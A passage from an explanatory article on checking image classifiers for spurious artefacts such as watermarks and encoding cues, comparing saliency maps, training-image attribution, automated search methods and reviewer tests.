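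Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for auditing an existing network, but Zhou and colleagues used a different, gradient-based version, so the two studies' evidence can't simply be combined. A team can't use Attri-Net to audit a ResNet-50, because Attri-Net's maps show only what Attri-Net relies on. The team would have to deploy Attri-Net instead, which may be acceptable because the two models were about equally accurate in this experiment. Sun and colleagues helped to develop Attri-Net, so an independent comparison would be useful. They also did not test whether people could use the maps, which they consider the ultimate test.

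### When the inspected image lacks the artefact

Many planted-artefact tests compute maps on images that show the artefact, but an auditor who inspects a random sample may not have any such images. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from 2022, examines this case using two networks, one trained on pictures in which every cat had a watermark and the other on pictures in which half of the cats had one.

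When every cat had a watermark, the maps often highlighted the corner where the mark belonged even if it was missing, though less clearly. When only half did, the network classified many unmarked cats as dogs, but very few of their maps highlighted the empty corner. According to the article, some of these mistakes may have had other causes. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A method that covers parts of a picture can hide a watermark but can't add a missing one.

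Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, looked for the artefact in the training images. They put a red square on the training pictures of sheep and trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. It often classified sheep without the square as cows. For one such picture, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, so an auditor would have learned nothing about the cause from the map.

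Their method extends to images the approach that *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* introduced for text. It measures how similarly a training image and a test image would change the network's parameters $\theta$ if the network learned from each of them:

$$S=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}},\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. A high value of $S$ means that learning from the training image would also reduce the error on the test image. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image gives a map of that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image was a sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

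Bacha and George also checked that such maps find influential pixels. Using small photographs, they kept only the highest-scoring 10% of a training image's pixels and trained the network on the result for one step. This reduced the error on the test image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10% of pixels.

The sheep example is still an easy one, because the square was bright red and apparently on all the training sheep, so any influential sheep would have had it. The auditor also needs misclassified images to start from. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, the network will misclassify few of them, but those few are the best place to look.

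### Automating the search since 2025

*Mask of truth* notes that methods for detecting bias often require someone to know about the bias in advance. Several recent studies try to reduce that dependence or measure detection more directly.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines the maps of many images by dividing each image into segments and ranking the segments by their average relevance. In a test with horses and zebras, a growing share of the training images had a watermark that indicated a zebra. At a share of 25%, the watermark ranked about 2.3 on average among 12 segments, although it changed accuracy by only 3.6 points. The maps therefore gave an early warning, but they were less useful for judging how serious the problem was, because the rank only moved to about 1.5 as the effect on accuracy grew to 50 points. The researchers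 had also chosen the segments and made the watermark one of them, which an auditor who didn't suspect the watermark could not do.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) is unusual in reporting both detection rates and false-alarm rates. It tests classifiers that take an image and a text together, with a shortcut planted in one or the other. The method estimates how much the image and the text each contribute to a prediction and flags predictions where the balance is unusual for that model. It flagged all the predictions that followed an image shortcut and 73.8% of those that followed a text shortcut, with no false alarms. A looser threshold raised detection of text shortcuts to 81.0%, with false-alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on the two datasets. Each group had only 10 or 15 inputs before filtering, so the true false-alarm rate at the stricter threshold could easily be a few per cent. The method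 shows only whether the image or the text is responsible, so it would not help audit an ordinary image classifier.

Other researchers automate the human part of the search. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for features that a network uses to recognise a class even though they rarely occur with that class. Without anyone inspecting images, it found that a network relied on graffiti to recognise freight cars and bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds. Earlier work had already found both, so the results support the method but don't show how well it finds unknown artefacts.

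*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent that lists possible biases, writes code to test them and revises the list after each experiment. This is promising for audits because the agent tests each bias it suspects. *LVLM Aided Alignment of Task Specific Vision Models* (2026) gives a vision-language model an expert's description of each class and uses the model to look for shortcuts in the explanations. The expert only has to describe the intended features, not the artefact. But if a map highlights a watermark that the classifier does not rely on, an automated reader may raise the same false alarm as a human reader.

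### What to do in each case

The right check depends on whether the artefact is visible, whether the inspected images contain it, and whether anyone suspects it.

| Artefact | If someone suspects it | If nobody suspects it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and in the inspected images | Edit it in and out, and compare maps with a control model | Look for recurring highlights, then test each by editing |
| Visible but not in the inspected images | Paste a real copy into them | Inspect the model's errors and the training images behind them |
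| Diffuse, such as blur, colour or file compression | Change the property across the whole image | Try a fixed set of whole-image changes, and use data from another source |

For a suspected visible artefact, the edit has to settle whether the model relies on it, because maps of sound models highlight tags too.

If nobody suspects an artefact, it helps to ask something more specific than whether a map looks right. Reviewers can list every feature outside the intended one that the maps repeatedly highlight, and the team can then test each one. The warned participants in the user study rejected the faulty model only when the explanation came with a named concept. The sample should include training images from every class, since a rare artefact may not appear in a small test set.

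Pixel maps help least with diffuse artefacts. Google PAIR's article describes a network that told animals apart by colour. Its maps highlighted faces and bodies, so an auditor would probably have approved it. Changing the suspected property works better. Kuturin and colleagues trained a detector of AI-generated review photographs whose area under the precision-recall curve was 0.9999 on held-out data, where 1 is perfect. When they re-encoded the generated images, the score fell to 0.7254, because the detector had relied heavily on how the image files were encoded, which no one can see in a picture. The researchers warn that repairing only one class moves the shortcut instead of removing it, so both classes need the same treatment.

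A team with no particular artefact in mind can apply the same slight blur, recompression, colour change and brightness change to a few hundred images from all classes. Damaging images often lowers a model's confidence, so a general drop is weak evidence of an artefact. A consistent shift towards one class is more suspicious, because blurring would cause it if that class had blurred backgrounds in training.

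A team can test its attribution method on planted artefacts, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, and it can also test its reviewers. It gives them a mix of sound and faulty models without saying which are which or what the artefacts are. The share of faulty models the reviewers catch estimates how often the team's audit finds an unsuspected artefact, and the share of sound models they reject estimates its false-alarm rate. Ten faulty models give only a rough estimate, because if reviewers catch six, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.
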